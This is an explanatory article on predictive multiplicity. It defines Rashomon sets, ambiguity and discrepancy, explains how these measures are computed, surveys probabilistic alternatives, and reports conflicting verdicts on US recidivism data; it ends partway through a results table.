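# Predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases

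## What does it mean for equally accurate models to disagree?

Some prediction problems in machine learning show predictive multiplicity, meaning that several models are almost equally accurate overall but give opposite answers on particular cases. For example, a bank may have two models that predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each is right about nine applicants in ten, but one may approve an applicant whom the other rejects, and the bank can't tell from their accuracy which answer to believe. The standard examples come from lending and criminal justice, but the same thing can happen when an analyst uses a simpler model to describe a complicated one, since several simple models may fit it equally well.

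### Scores and single cases

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", or "wrong" and "not wrong". The class it assigns is its verdict on that case. Developers build classifiers from past cases that each have a label, the class that counts as correct. They usually divide these cases into a training set and a test set. An algorithm fits the model by adjusting it until its verdicts match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The test set isn't used in fitting, so it gives a fairer idea of how the model will do on new cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020), for example, puts 80% of its cases in the training set and 20% in the test set. The error rate on either set is the share of its cases on which verdict and label differ, and accuracy is the remaining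 share.

An error rate shows how often a model makes mistakes but not on which cases. Suppose a panel of people has labelled ten acts as wrong or not wrong, and a developer tries two short rules. Rule A classifies an act as wrong if it harms someone, and Rule B classifies an act as wrong if it breaks a promise.

| Act | Harms someone | Breaks a promise | Panel's label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
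| 1–4 | yes | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5–8 | no | no | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| 9 | yes | no | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| 10 | no | yes | wrong | not wrong | wrong |

Each rule matches the panel on nine of the ten acts, so both are 90% accurate. Rule A misses act 10 and rule B misses act 9, so they give opposite verdicts on both acts. The accuracy figure doesn't show which rule is right about act 9. In an example this small, the developer can look up which rule was right about acts of that kind. But real cases may have dozens of features, and a new case seldom exactly matches a labelled one. The developer then has to rely on the rules' overall accuracy scores, which are equal.

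### The set of equally good models

Marx and his co-authors start from a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy, and ask which other models do about as well. "About as well" needs a number. The error tolerance, written ε, is how much worse than the baseline a model may score and still count as equally good. All models of a given class whose error is within ε of the baseline's make up the Rashomon set. If h₀ is the baseline, H the class of models under consideration and R(h) the error rate of a model h, then

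S(ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set. Every member other than the baseline is a competing model, and a problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's in at least one case. They measure the amount of conflict in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction at least one competing model would change, and discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single competing model could change.

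Multiplicity depends on how someone poses the problem, including which class H they choose. Suppose H contains only rules with one condition, and rule A is the baseline. Rule B then belongs to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero. But if H also admits rules that join two conditions with "or", the rule "wrong if the act harms someone or breaks a promise" matches the panel on all ten acts. It becomes the baseline, and rules A and B drop out of the set at any tolerance below ten percentage points. Marx and colleagues are explicit about this dependence in their own experiments. Their baseline has provably the lowest training error in its class, so better fitting could not remove the conflict. Only a different dataset, class of models or set of constraints on the models could do so.

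The tolerance is needed because the baseline's error, though the lowest, is measured on a finite sample. A model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use, and Marx and colleagues argue that a developer could not defend ruling it out over so small a difference. They recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in deployment, and suggest estimating it from the statistical uncertainty in the error rate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) say in *Model Multiplicity* that accuracies of 97.8989% and 97.8990% are indistinguishable for practical purposes, although what counts as indistinguishable may depend on the context.

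Researchers differ on which cases they use to measure error. Marx and colleagues use the training set, which is reasonable for the simple linear models they study: on one of their datasets, the baseline's error was 32.7% in training and 33.4% on the test set. Researchers who work with neural networks (models built from layers of simple numerical units, with connection strengths, or weights, that training adjusts) generally use cases held out of training. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is now possible to list or represent the whole Rashomon set for some simpler classes of model, including decision trees. This is generally not possible for neural networks, so Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained the same network 100 times under varying chance conditions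 and kept the runs that came within ε of the best one. Such a pool can reveal conflicting predictions but cannot rule them out, since it contains only the models that this training procedure happened to reach.

The number of models in the set is also a poor guide to how much they disagree. When Apicella and colleagues varied only the random starting weights, they often got fewer near-best networks than when they varied only the order of the training examples, but those networks disagreed more.

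### From conflicting explanations to conflicting verdicts

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident in court. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed it to describe how a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. He quotes a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder that already told statisticians to expect data to support several models almost equally. The phrase "Rashomon set" came later, and D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, credits it to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici.

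Breiman's easiest example is a regression that uses five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1% of the best. Breiman sketches three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation gives a different list of "important" variables. Breiman also removed a random 2–3% of the training data for a decision tree, which classifies a case through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The new tree could be quite different but have almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

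Breiman used these examples to criticize a common practice in statistics. Many statisticians fitted a simple equation to data, checked that the fit was acceptable, and then treated the equation as a description of the process that had produced the data. Breiman asks the reader to imagine two statisticians who do this with the same data and arrive at different models. Both models pass the usual checks, but they lead to different conclusions about how nature works. If the data cannot show which model is right, neither statistician is justified in drawing those conclusions. This argument is about explanations, and it leaves open whether the two models would also give different answers about any individual case. Breiman's 32 solutions do not settle that question either, because the paper reports their test errors but not how often their answers differed.

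Marx and colleagues observe that many models now exist only to predict, and that in lending or in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the predictions affect people. If competing models give conflicting predictions, the choice of model decides what happens to someone, even when nobody is using the model to learn about the underlying mechanism. Marx's group introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for these conflicts and tested for them on American criminal-justice records. By 2025 the topic had become a large part of the field. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity and classed 35% of them as dealing with conflicting predictions.

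Rules A and B show the difference between conflicting explanations and conflicting verdicts. Without acts 9 and 10, both rules match the panel on all eight remaining acts, but the verdict "wrong" rests on harm under one rule and on a broken promise under the other. With acts 9 and 10 included, their verdicts conflict too. Black and colleagues cite a less artificial pair, two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every case, although one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. They use the term "procedural multiplicity" for differences in how models reach their verdicts, and treat predictive multiplicity as a special case of it, because models that give different verdicts must differ somewhere in how they work.

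When the explanations of two models conflict, their verdicts will therefore often conflict too, on cases that have not yet come up. Black and colleagues point out that two models which draw the boundary between the classes in different places must differ on some possible input, even if no such input occurs in the available data. A developer who had seen only acts 1 to 8 could not have told from the verdicts that the choice between rules A and B mattered until act 9 arrived.

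### Networks and surrogates

Two neural networks can be equally accurate, like rules A and B, and still disagree on individual cases. D'Amour thinks the Rashomon effect is even more pronounced in neural networks than in simple models, because networks have so many more adjustable parts. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained several versions of image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language systems and clinical risk models. The versions usually differed only in their random starting weights and scored nearly the same on the test set. The team then gave them stress tests, such as classifying pixelated images. Scores varied far more on these than on the test set, sometimes about ten times as much. Two classifiers that score differently on the same stress test must disagree on at least some of its cases, so their nearly identical test-set scores had hidden some disagreement.

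Networks that agree on a case may still agree for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same verdict on the same input and compared which features seemed to count most towards it. On standard image collections, their networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point across 100 runs, but the features did not always match. They caution that a mismatch is not conclusive proof that two networks work by different mechanisms, because the methods that assign importance to features only give evidence about what a verdict rests on.

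Once analysts have chosen one network, they may want to understand how it classifies cases. Nobody can read this from the network's numbers, so analysts often build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules that reproduces the network's classifications. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an early and influential method in the 1990s. The algorithm treats the network as a black box. It runs the original training cases and artificial ones through the network, records the class assigned to each, and grows a decision tree that sorts the cases in the same way.

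The right score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of test cases on which its prediction matches the network's. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat all of the network's mistakes. On heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik found that the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the surrogate, a decision tree, 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%.

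If a network's verdicts replace the panel's labels in the table of ten acts, rules A and B become two surrogates of that network. Each has a fidelity of 90%, yet they give opposite verdicts on acts 9 and 10. The definitions of baseline, tolerance and Rashomon set still apply, with disagreement with the network in place of error. Whether equally faithful surrogates of one network agree is therefore a separate question from whether equally accurate networks agree. A hundred networks might all give the same verdict on a case where each network's surrogates disagree with one another, or the networks might disagree on a case where every surrogate matches its own network.

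Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, make nearly the same distinction, calling the network the "teacher" and the surrogate the "student". An explanation can vary because a different sample of artificial cases produces a different student, even when the teacher stays fixed, or because the teacher itself is uncertain. An analyst can reduce the first kind of variation by generating as many artificial cases as needed and having the teacher classify them, but uncertainty about the teacher shrinks only with more real training data. *Approximation Trees* (2018), an earlier paper on the same problem, warned that many trees built to explain a model may reflect the particular data used to build them more than the model's own structure.

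Zhou and colleagues offer a procedure that keeps adding artificial cases until repeated runs would very probably select the same student. The number of cases required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best candidate and its rival, so halving the gap quadruples the sample, and they have to cap the sample size for close rivals. They compare students by structure, for example which feature a tree uses at each split, so their work concerns explanations. A larger sample makes it more certain which student is best, but a runner-up with only slightly lower fidelity remains in the Rashomon set, and its verdicts still conflict with the winner's.

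Both questions bear on hard moral cases, where informed people disagree or moral considerations conflict. Suppose an analyst extracts a rule list from a network trained on moral judgements, and the list labels such a case "wrong". Another list of equal fidelity might label it "not wrong", and so might another network of equal accuracy. The analyst can settle the conflict between the lists, at least about the verdict, by running the case through the network. A conflict between networks has no comparable check when the people who would have to label the case disagree.

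## How are ambiguity and discrepancy defined and computed?

Marx and colleagues introduced ambiguity and discrepancy, two ways to measure how many predictions depend on the choice of model. To compute either one, an analyst compares the baseline model's predictions with those of the competing models on the same n cases.

### The two formulas

Write xᵢ for the features of case i, and let 1[...] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sign Σᵢ means a sum over all the cases. Over the Rashomon set S(ε), ambiguity A(ε) and discrepancy D(ε) are then

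A(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( max over h in S(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)] )

D(ε) = max over h in S(ε) of ( (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)] )

Ambiguity is the proportion of cases for which at least one model in the Rashomon set gives a different prediction from the baseline model. To compute it, one checks each case against the models in the set, counts the cases where any of them differs from the baseline, and divides by n, the total number of cases. Discrepancy is the largest proportion of cases on which any single model in the set differs from the baseline. It is computed by counting the differing cases for each model, dividing each count by n, and taking the largest result.

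The two formulas differ only in where they take the maximum over competing models. Ambiguity takes it inside the sum, so the conflicting prediction for each case can come from a different model. Discrepancy takes it outside, so all the conflicting predictions must come from the same model. Ambiguity is therefore at least as large as discrepancy, since every case that one model changes is also a case that some model changes. With k competing models, ambiguity is at most k times discrepancy, so the two are equal when there is only one competitor. For example, if rule A is the baseline and rule B is its only competitor, both measures are 20%, because the rules differ on two of the ten acts, 9 and 10.

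A developer who is thinking of replacing the deployed model needs to know the discrepancy, because only one model can take its place. Ambiguity matters more to the people the model classifies. It is the share of them whose verdict depends on which model the developer chooses, and Marx and colleagues think those people should have a say in the choice. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases that would be left without a verdict if a developer withheld it wherever some competing model disagrees.

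### Four classifiers and 100 points

Marx and colleagues use 100 points with two yes-or-no features to show how the measures differ. Each of the four combinations occurs 25 times, and the label is positive when exactly one feature is present. The last four columns show four classifiers' predictions.

| Features | Points | Label | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
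| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

All four are linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and gives a positive verdict if the total is above zero. On a plot of the two features, the boundary between its verdicts is a straight line. The four combinations are the corners of a square, with the positive labels at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates these from the other two. A classifier that got every corner right would need totals above zero at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). The total at the centre of the square is the average of the totals at either pair of opposite corners, so it would have to be both above zero and not above zero, which is impossible. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one corner wrong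 and misclassifies at least 25 points. Each of the four classifiers in the table gets exactly one corner wrong, so all four are optimal.

In this example, classifier a is the baseline and the tolerance is zero. Classifier b differs from a at (1, 0) and (1, 1), c at (0, 1) and (1, 1), and d at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Replacing a with any one of them changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. Together, b, c and d change the prediction at every corner, so the ambiguity is 100%. The result is the same with b, c or d as the baseline, because any two of the four classifiers differ on exactly 50 points.

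Collecting more data in the same proportions would not break the tie, because each classifier would still be wrong on a quarter of the points. Marx and colleagues make a related point about the standard techniques for choosing between models, which are designed to find the one that will do best on new data. All four classifiers here would do equally well on new data, so these techniques could not choose between them.

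### How large the measures can get

The baseline's error rate puts a ceiling on discrepancy:

D(ε) ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε

Marx and colleagues prove this bound with the triangle inequality, but simple counting is enough. Because there are only two classes, exactly one model is wrong in each case where a competing model h differs from the baseline h₀. The number of such cases therefore cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. The baseline's error rate is R(h₀), and h's is at most R(h₀) + ε because h belongs to the Rashomon set, so the two models differ on at most a fraction 2R(h₀) + ε of cases. This holds for every competing model, including the one that differs most from the baseline.

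Discrepancy reaches the ceiling only if some competing model's error rate exceeds the baseline's by the full tolerance and it gets right every case the baseline gets wrong. If both models are wrong about a case, they agree on it, so the case adds to both error rates but not to the differences. The share of cases on which they differ is therefore R(h₀) + R(h), minus twice the share that both get wrong. The four classifiers meet both conditions because the tolerance is zero and each is wrong at a different corner, so their discrepancy is 2 × 25%, the 50% found above.

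If two models have exactly equal error, each must be right on half of the cases they disagree about, since otherwise one would have fewer errors overall. For example, if a bank has two models that are both 95% accurate, each is right about only half of the applicants they disagree about, so their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model's prediction for those applicants.

The ceiling on discrepancy is informative only when the baseline is accurate. With an error rate of 5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, no competing model can change more than 11% of the predictions. On one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, the baseline has a training error of 32.7%, so the ceiling at the same tolerance is 66.4%, which rules out very little. They conclude that analysts should measure ambiguity and discrepancy against the best baseline they can find, because a poor one leaves more room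 for disagreement. The argument holds regardless of where the labels came from, including a neural network.

Ambiguity has no comparable upper bound. In the example it is 100% although the baseline is wrong on only a quarter of the points, and the gap between ambiguity and baseline error can be far wider. Suppose a baseline makes no errors on 100 cases, and for each case the model class includes a model that is wrong only on that case. At a tolerance of one percentage point, all 100 of these models belong to the Rashomon set. Each case then has a model that reverses its prediction, so ambiguity is 100%. But no model in the set can make more than one error, so discrepancy is only 1%. Hsu and Calmon (2022) also note in *Rashomon Capacity* that a small tolerance can produce a large ambiguity. An accurate baseline and a narrow tolerance ensure that switching models changes few predictions, but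 any particular person's prediction may be among those that change.

### Computing the measures exactly

A program can compute the maximum in either formula for small decision trees by listing them all, but it cannot do this for linear classifiers because there are infinitely many. Marx and colleagues instead compute each measure by searching for the best model of a particular kind.

For ambiguity they test one person at a time. Suppose the baseline predicts that a certain defendant will reoffend. The analyst considers only those linear classifiers that predict the opposite for this defendant, and looks for the one with the fewest errors on the training set. In symbols, the task for case i is to

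minimise R(g) over all g in H, subject to g(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

To test whether a defendant's case is ambiguous, the analyst finds the most accurate classifier that reverses the baseline model h₀'s prediction for that defendant. If this classifier's error is at most R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the baseline's error and ε is the allowed increase, it is a competing model and the case is ambiguous. If its error is higher, no competing model can reverse the prediction, because every other classifier that reverses it makes at least as many errors. The analyst repeats the test for everyone in the dataset, and the ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction a competing model can reverse.

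The winner's error minus the baseline's is the accuracy lost by reversing that prediction. This loss does not depend on ε, so a single round of tests gives the ambiguity at every tolerance. In the example with 100 points, the loss was zero at every point. Now suppose that 40 points lie at (0, 0) and 20 at each of the other corners. Classifiers a, b and c are then wrong on 20 points each, but d is wrong on 40. With a as the baseline, b and c can still reverse the predictions at three corners with no loss of accuracy. But reversing the prediction at (0, 0) requires d or a less accurate classifier, which raises the error by at least 20 percentage points. Ambiguity is therefore 60% for any tolerance below 20 percentage points and 100% for any tolerance of 20 or more.

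The constraint in this test uses the person's features and the baseline's prediction but not the label, so an analyst can apply the test to someone outside the dataset or to a case whose correct label is unknown or disputed. The analyst still needs the training set, but only to count the opposing classifier's errors on other cases.

Discrepancy requires a different search. Here the analyst looks for the model that agrees with the baseline as rarely as possible without exceeding the error limit:

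minimise the number of cases with h(xᵢ) = h₀(xᵢ), subject to R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

Computing discrepancy produces both a number and the competing model that would change the most predictions, so the developer can inspect that model. The error limit is part of the optimization problem, so each tolerance needs its own search. Marx and colleagues run the searches in order of increasing tolerance and start each one from the previous solution, which still satisfies the looser limit.

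Ordinary training methods cannot solve either problem exactly. As the weights of a linear classifier change gradually, its number of errors stays constant for a while and then jumps, which gives a method that adjusts the weights in small steps no direction to follow. Standard software therefore minimises a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss used in logistic regression. But Marx and colleagues warn that models which nearly minimise the substitute may differ considerably from those that nearly minimise the error rate. Counting conflicts among models that nearly minimise the substitute could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

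They instead use mixed-integer programs, which are optimization problems where some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Here the classifier's weights can vary continuously, and each case has a marker that must be 0 or 1. In the test for ambiguity, a marker of 1 means that the classifier is wrong about the case. An inequality connects each marker to the weights. It forces the classifier to put the case on the correct side of its boundary when the marker is 0, but a large constant cancels this requirement when the marker is 1. The program minimizes the sum of the markers, which is the number of errors. For discrepancy, the markers record agreement with the baseline, and a further inequality enforces the error limit.

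Commercial and open-source solvers for such programs typically use branch and bound. The solver fixes a marker at 0 in one branch of the search and at 1 in another, then keeps dividing each branch the same way. It abandons a branch as soon as even an optimistic estimate for it is worse than a solution already found. It also tracks two numbers, the fewest errors of any classifier found so far and a lower limit on the errors any classifier can make. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has proved that its solution is the best possible.

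This proof is the exact method's main advantage over training many models and comparing them, which cannot rule out a conflict. In an imperfect check, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings and found less than half the conflict that the exact method found on the same records.

The lowest error count found so far and the floor are useful even if the solver runs out of time. Suppose the baseline makes 250 errors on 1,000 cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, so the limit is 260 errors. If the solver has found an opposing classifier with 258 errors, the case is ambiguous, even if a better classifier exists. If the floor has risen to 265, the case is not ambiguous, even though the solver hasn't found the best opposing classifier. If the best classifier so far makes 270 errors and the floor is 255, the case is undecided. The analyst can then report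 ambiguity as a range, with the undecided cases counted as unambiguous at the low end and ambiguous at the high end.

Computing ambiguity is slow because it takes one program per case, and the datasets contain thousands of cases. For each dataset, Marx and colleagues allowed at most six hours each for fitting the baseline, computing discrepancy and computing ambiguity. To speed up the ambiguity computation, they kept every classifier they found that reversed the baseline's prediction for a case. Such a classifier often reverses the predictions for other cases too, and gives the solver a good starting point for them.

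Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) argue in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* that these exact programs are slow and work only for linear classifiers. They replace the count of agreements with a smoother measure. For each case, they multiply its signed distance from the baseline's boundary by its signed distance from the new model's boundary, where the sign shows which side the case is on. The product is positive only if both models put the case on the same side, so capping the average of the positive products pushes the new model towards disagreement. A tighter cap pushes it harder. The resulting problem is convex, so any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. The method also covers some classifiers with curved boundaries. Ali and colleagues got results comparable to the exact method's up to 10,000 times faster. Any model their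 method finds within the error limit is a genuine competitor, but unlike the exact programs, it cannot prove that no competitor exists when it fails to find one.

### Choosing the tolerance

Neither measure can fall as ε grows, because a wider tolerance still includes every model that a narrower one did. A developer could therefore choose a small ε to report little conflict, and a critic could choose a large one to report more, so the choice needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. Too small an ε excludes models that might do better than the baseline in practice, while too large an ε includes models that really are worse, and their conflicting predictions are a weak reason to doubt the baseline.

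The choice of ε is usually justified statistically. Watson-Daniels and colleagues say that ε should reflect the uncertainty in the baseline's measured performance, which they suggest estimating by bootstrapping. The analyst draws many samples from the data, each the same size as the original and allowing repeated cases, and measures the error on each. The spread of the results shows how much the error rate depends on which cases happened to be in the data. Hsu and Calmon set the limit for the Rashomon set at the upper end of a confidence interval obtained this way. Marx and colleagues mention a more cautious option, a generalization bound, which is a formula that limits how far a model's error on new cases is likely to exceed its error in training.

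The tolerance should shrink as data accumulate under the statistical approach, usually in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a model with a true error rate of 25%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.43 points with 10,000. More data will eventually remove conflicts that exist only because there are too few cases to tell a better model from a worse one, but not conflicts between equally good models, such as the four classifiers.

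Even when the tolerance ε is chosen on principle, reporting results for only one value can mislead, because a small change in ε may cause a large jump in ambiguity or discrepancy. Marx and colleagues therefore plot both measures against all tolerances. Readers can then see whether the result depends on the exact choice of ε, and the developer doesn't have to fix it in advance.

A developer might also judge two models equally good by standards other than error. Watson-Daniels and colleagues allow others, such as how well a model ranks people by risk, or whether events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues generalize this to a list of standards, each with its own tolerance, and count two models as equally good only if they differ by no more than the tolerance on every one. Adding a standard can remove models from the Rashomon set but cannot add any, so ambiguity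 and discrepancy stay the same or fall.

### One dissenter or a million

The main weakness of ambiguity is that it counts a case the same way whether one model disagrees with the baseline or a million do. Suppose 100 equally accurate models estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, and the bank rejects anyone above 50%. For the first applicant, 99 models give 90% and one gives 10%. For the second, 50 models give 90% and 50 give 10%. For the third, 50 give 51% and 50 give 49%. If the baseline model rejects all three applicants, each has at least one model that would accept them, so each adds the same amount to the ambiguity. But the first applicant's rejection looks much firmer than the second's, and the estimates for the third differ by only two percentage points.

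Discrepancy has part of the same problem. It accounts for how many predictions a model changes, but it depends entirely on the one model in the set that changes the most, however unusual that model is.

Several researchers have proposed measures that give more than a yes or no for each case, and some of these capture the size of the disagreement. Hsu and Calmon point out that converting probabilities to verdicts can exaggerate conflict, since estimates of 49% and 51% become opposite verdicts. The conversion can also hide conflict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues constructed a dataset of 400 points and two models that perform almost equally well and give the same verdict on every point. For one point, the baseline model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the other model 40.0%. A doctor might well make different treatment decisions based on those two estimates.

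Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore work with the probabilities themselves. The viable prediction range of a case runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the Rashomon set gives it, although the models may not produce every value in between. To get a measure for the whole dataset, the analyst chooses a threshold δ for how large a shift in probability counts as a conflict, perhaps five percentage points in one application and 30 in another. If g₀(xᵢ) is the baseline's probability for case i, δ-ambiguity is

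A(ε, δ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ max over g in S(ε) of |g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

For models that predict probabilities, ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline model's by δ or more. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases for which any single competing model's prediction differs by that much.

The computation works as before, except that the analyst forces a probability instead of a verdict. If the baseline gives an applicant a 30% risk and δ is 20 points, the analyst finds the best model that gives the applicant at least 50% and the best that gives at most 10%, then checks whether either is within the tolerance. Watson-Daniels and colleagues do this for logistic regression and measure performance by its smooth loss, so each search is a convex problem that needs no 0-or-1 markers, although computing discrepancy still requires them.

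Rashomon capacity, the measure that Hsu and Calmon propose, condenses the spread of probabilities for one case into a single number. Each model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The analyst gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and finds the central list q that is closest to the models' outputs on average. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The analyst then chooses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. If w(h) is the weight of model h, the capacity m(x) of case x is

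m(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w of ( min over q of Σₕ w(h) · KL(h(x) ‖ q) )

With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 1 and the number of classes. It is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and it reaches the number of classes only if each class has a model that predicts it with certainty. It never falls when the Rashomon set grows, which Hsu and Calmon require of any good measure of multiplicity. They prove that, for each case, a subset of models no larger than the number of classes is enough to determine the capacity. For two classes, these are the models with the highest and lowest probabilities, so the capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range. It does not show where the range lies, since ranges of 10–30% and 70–90% have the same capacity. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the probabilities are far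 apart. For example, two models that give 10% and 90% produce a capacity of only 1.44 out of a possible 2.

These measures answer only half of the objection. They distinguish the third applicant from the other two, but they depend on the most extreme models in the set, so one model that disagrees with the rest affects them as much as 50 would. To distinguish the first applicant from the second, a measure has to take into account how many models predict each outcome.

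Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of models that give opposite predictions on a case. Self-consistency, a measure from Cooper and colleagues (2024), is the probability that two models agree on a case when the same procedure has trained them on different samples of data, so it is close to the complement of pairwise disagreement. The ensemble margin is the distance between the models' average probability and 50%. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) use this margin in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* and compare it with several other measures, including prediction variance, the average squared distance of the models' probabilities from their mean. They also use "discrepancy" for the share of models that dissent on one case, which is not the quantity Marx and colleagues defined.

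For the three loan applicants, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Applicant 1: 99 models at 90%, one at 10% | Applicant 2: 50 at 90%, 50 at 10% | Applicant 3: 50 at 51%, 50 at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts towards ambiguity | yes | yes | yes |
| Viable prediction range | 10–90% | 10–90% | 49–51% |
| Counts towards δ-ambiguity (δ = 20 points) | yes | yes | no |
| Rashomon capacity (1 to 2) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
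| Pairwise disagreement | 2% | 51% | 51% |
| Ensemble margin (0 to 0.5) | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction variance | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

Pairwise disagreement and the ensemble margin distinguish the first applicant from the second, but not the second from the third. An average of 50% may mean that the models are split between two confident answers or are all unsure. Prediction variance distinguishes all three applicants, but it ranks the third the least contested, even though half of the models would have approved that applicant.

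Models can agree on a case that lies very close to their decision boundaries, so Banerjee and colleagues also alter the input slightly many times and measure how much each model's predicted probability changes. Their consistency score is the ensemble margin minus the average change. To test it on language tasks, they trained 100 versions of a language model per task, all within three percentage points of the best one's error. They checked how well scores from one, five or ten of these models predicted the disagreement among all 100. The consistency score and a close variant did better than the margin or the average change alone. Most of the improvement came from using five models instead of one, so a rough estimate of the disagreement on a case may not require many models.

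Unlike ambiguity, measures that count models, such as pairwise disagreement, depend on how models are drawn from the set. If the set is infinite, as with the linear classifiers within a given tolerance, the share of models that disagree is undefined until someone chooses a way to draw them. In practice the training procedure determines which models are drawn, so a kind of model it rarely produces will hardly affect pairwise disagreement, even if that kind is just as accurate as the rest. Adding models can also lower such a measure. If two models disagree on a case, their pairwise disagreement is 100%, and adding a third that agrees with either of them lowers it to 67%. Ambiguity can only rise as the pool grows, so an estimate from an incomplete pool is a lower bound. Ambiguity is the right measure for finding out whether any equally good model would have decided differently, while pairwise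 disagreement is better for estimating how likely another run of the same training procedure is to change the decision.

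## How many people get conflicting verdicts?

In published studies, the share of people whose verdict depends on the choice of model ranges from 4% to more than half. The share varies partly because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. It also varies because researchers differ in how thoroughly they search for competing models and in whether they measure the worst case or the disagreement to expect from ordinary training.

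### Recidivism records in the United States

Marx and colleagues made the first systematic count in 2020. They studied predictions of recidivism, a person's return to crime after an arrest or a prison sentence, because conflicting predictions there have serious ethical implications. One set of records came from the news organisation ProPublica, which gathered it in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. The others came from two Justice Department studies, one of felony defendants in large urban counties and one of people who left prison in 1994.

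From these records they built eight datasets, with between 5,380 and 114,522 cases each and about 20 features, such as age bracket, sex and number of earlier offences. The outcomes included rearrest for any crime, rearrest for a violent or drug-related crime, and failure to appear in court. Where one outcome was rarer, they repeated some of its records until both were equally common, so that guessing would be wrong half the time. They found that this balancing hardly affected the amount of multiplicity. The best linear classifiers were wrong on 31.8% to 37.9% of the test cases.

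At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. On the COMPAS arrest data, ambiguity was 44%, so at least one competing model would have reversed the prediction for almost half of the people. Discrepancy was 17%, so switching to one particular model would have reversed the prediction for about one in six.

The discrepancy of 17% is far below the maximum possible of about 66%, because the baseline and the competing model that contradicted it most made mostly the same mistakes. The baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases, the competing model was wrong on 33.6%, and they disagreed on 16.8%. Both were therefore wrong on about 25% of the cases, which is three-quarters of the baseline's errors. They also disagreed on 15.1% of the test cases, so the conflict was not limited to the data used to find the competing model.

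Marx and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for one defendant. The baseline predicted that this person would be rearrested. A second classifier, whose training and test errors were within a tenth of a percentage point of the baseline's, predicted no rearrest, although it made the same prediction as the baseline for almost everyone else. The baseline gave nearly all its weight to four features: being 46 or older, being female, having at least two earlier offences and having at least five. The model behind the 17% figure, which also predicted no rearrest, gave these features similar weight but also used being 25 or younger, having no earlier offences and facing only a misdemeanour charge.

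### Exact and ad hoc counts

These figures come from the exact method, which covers every linear classifier within the tolerance. Marx and colleagues also repeated the count with a method any analyst could run in standard software. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the same records, varying only the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Among the models that scored within one percentage point of the best, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

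| COMPAS arrest data, tolerance of one percentage point | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Every linear classifier within the tolerance | 44% | 17% |
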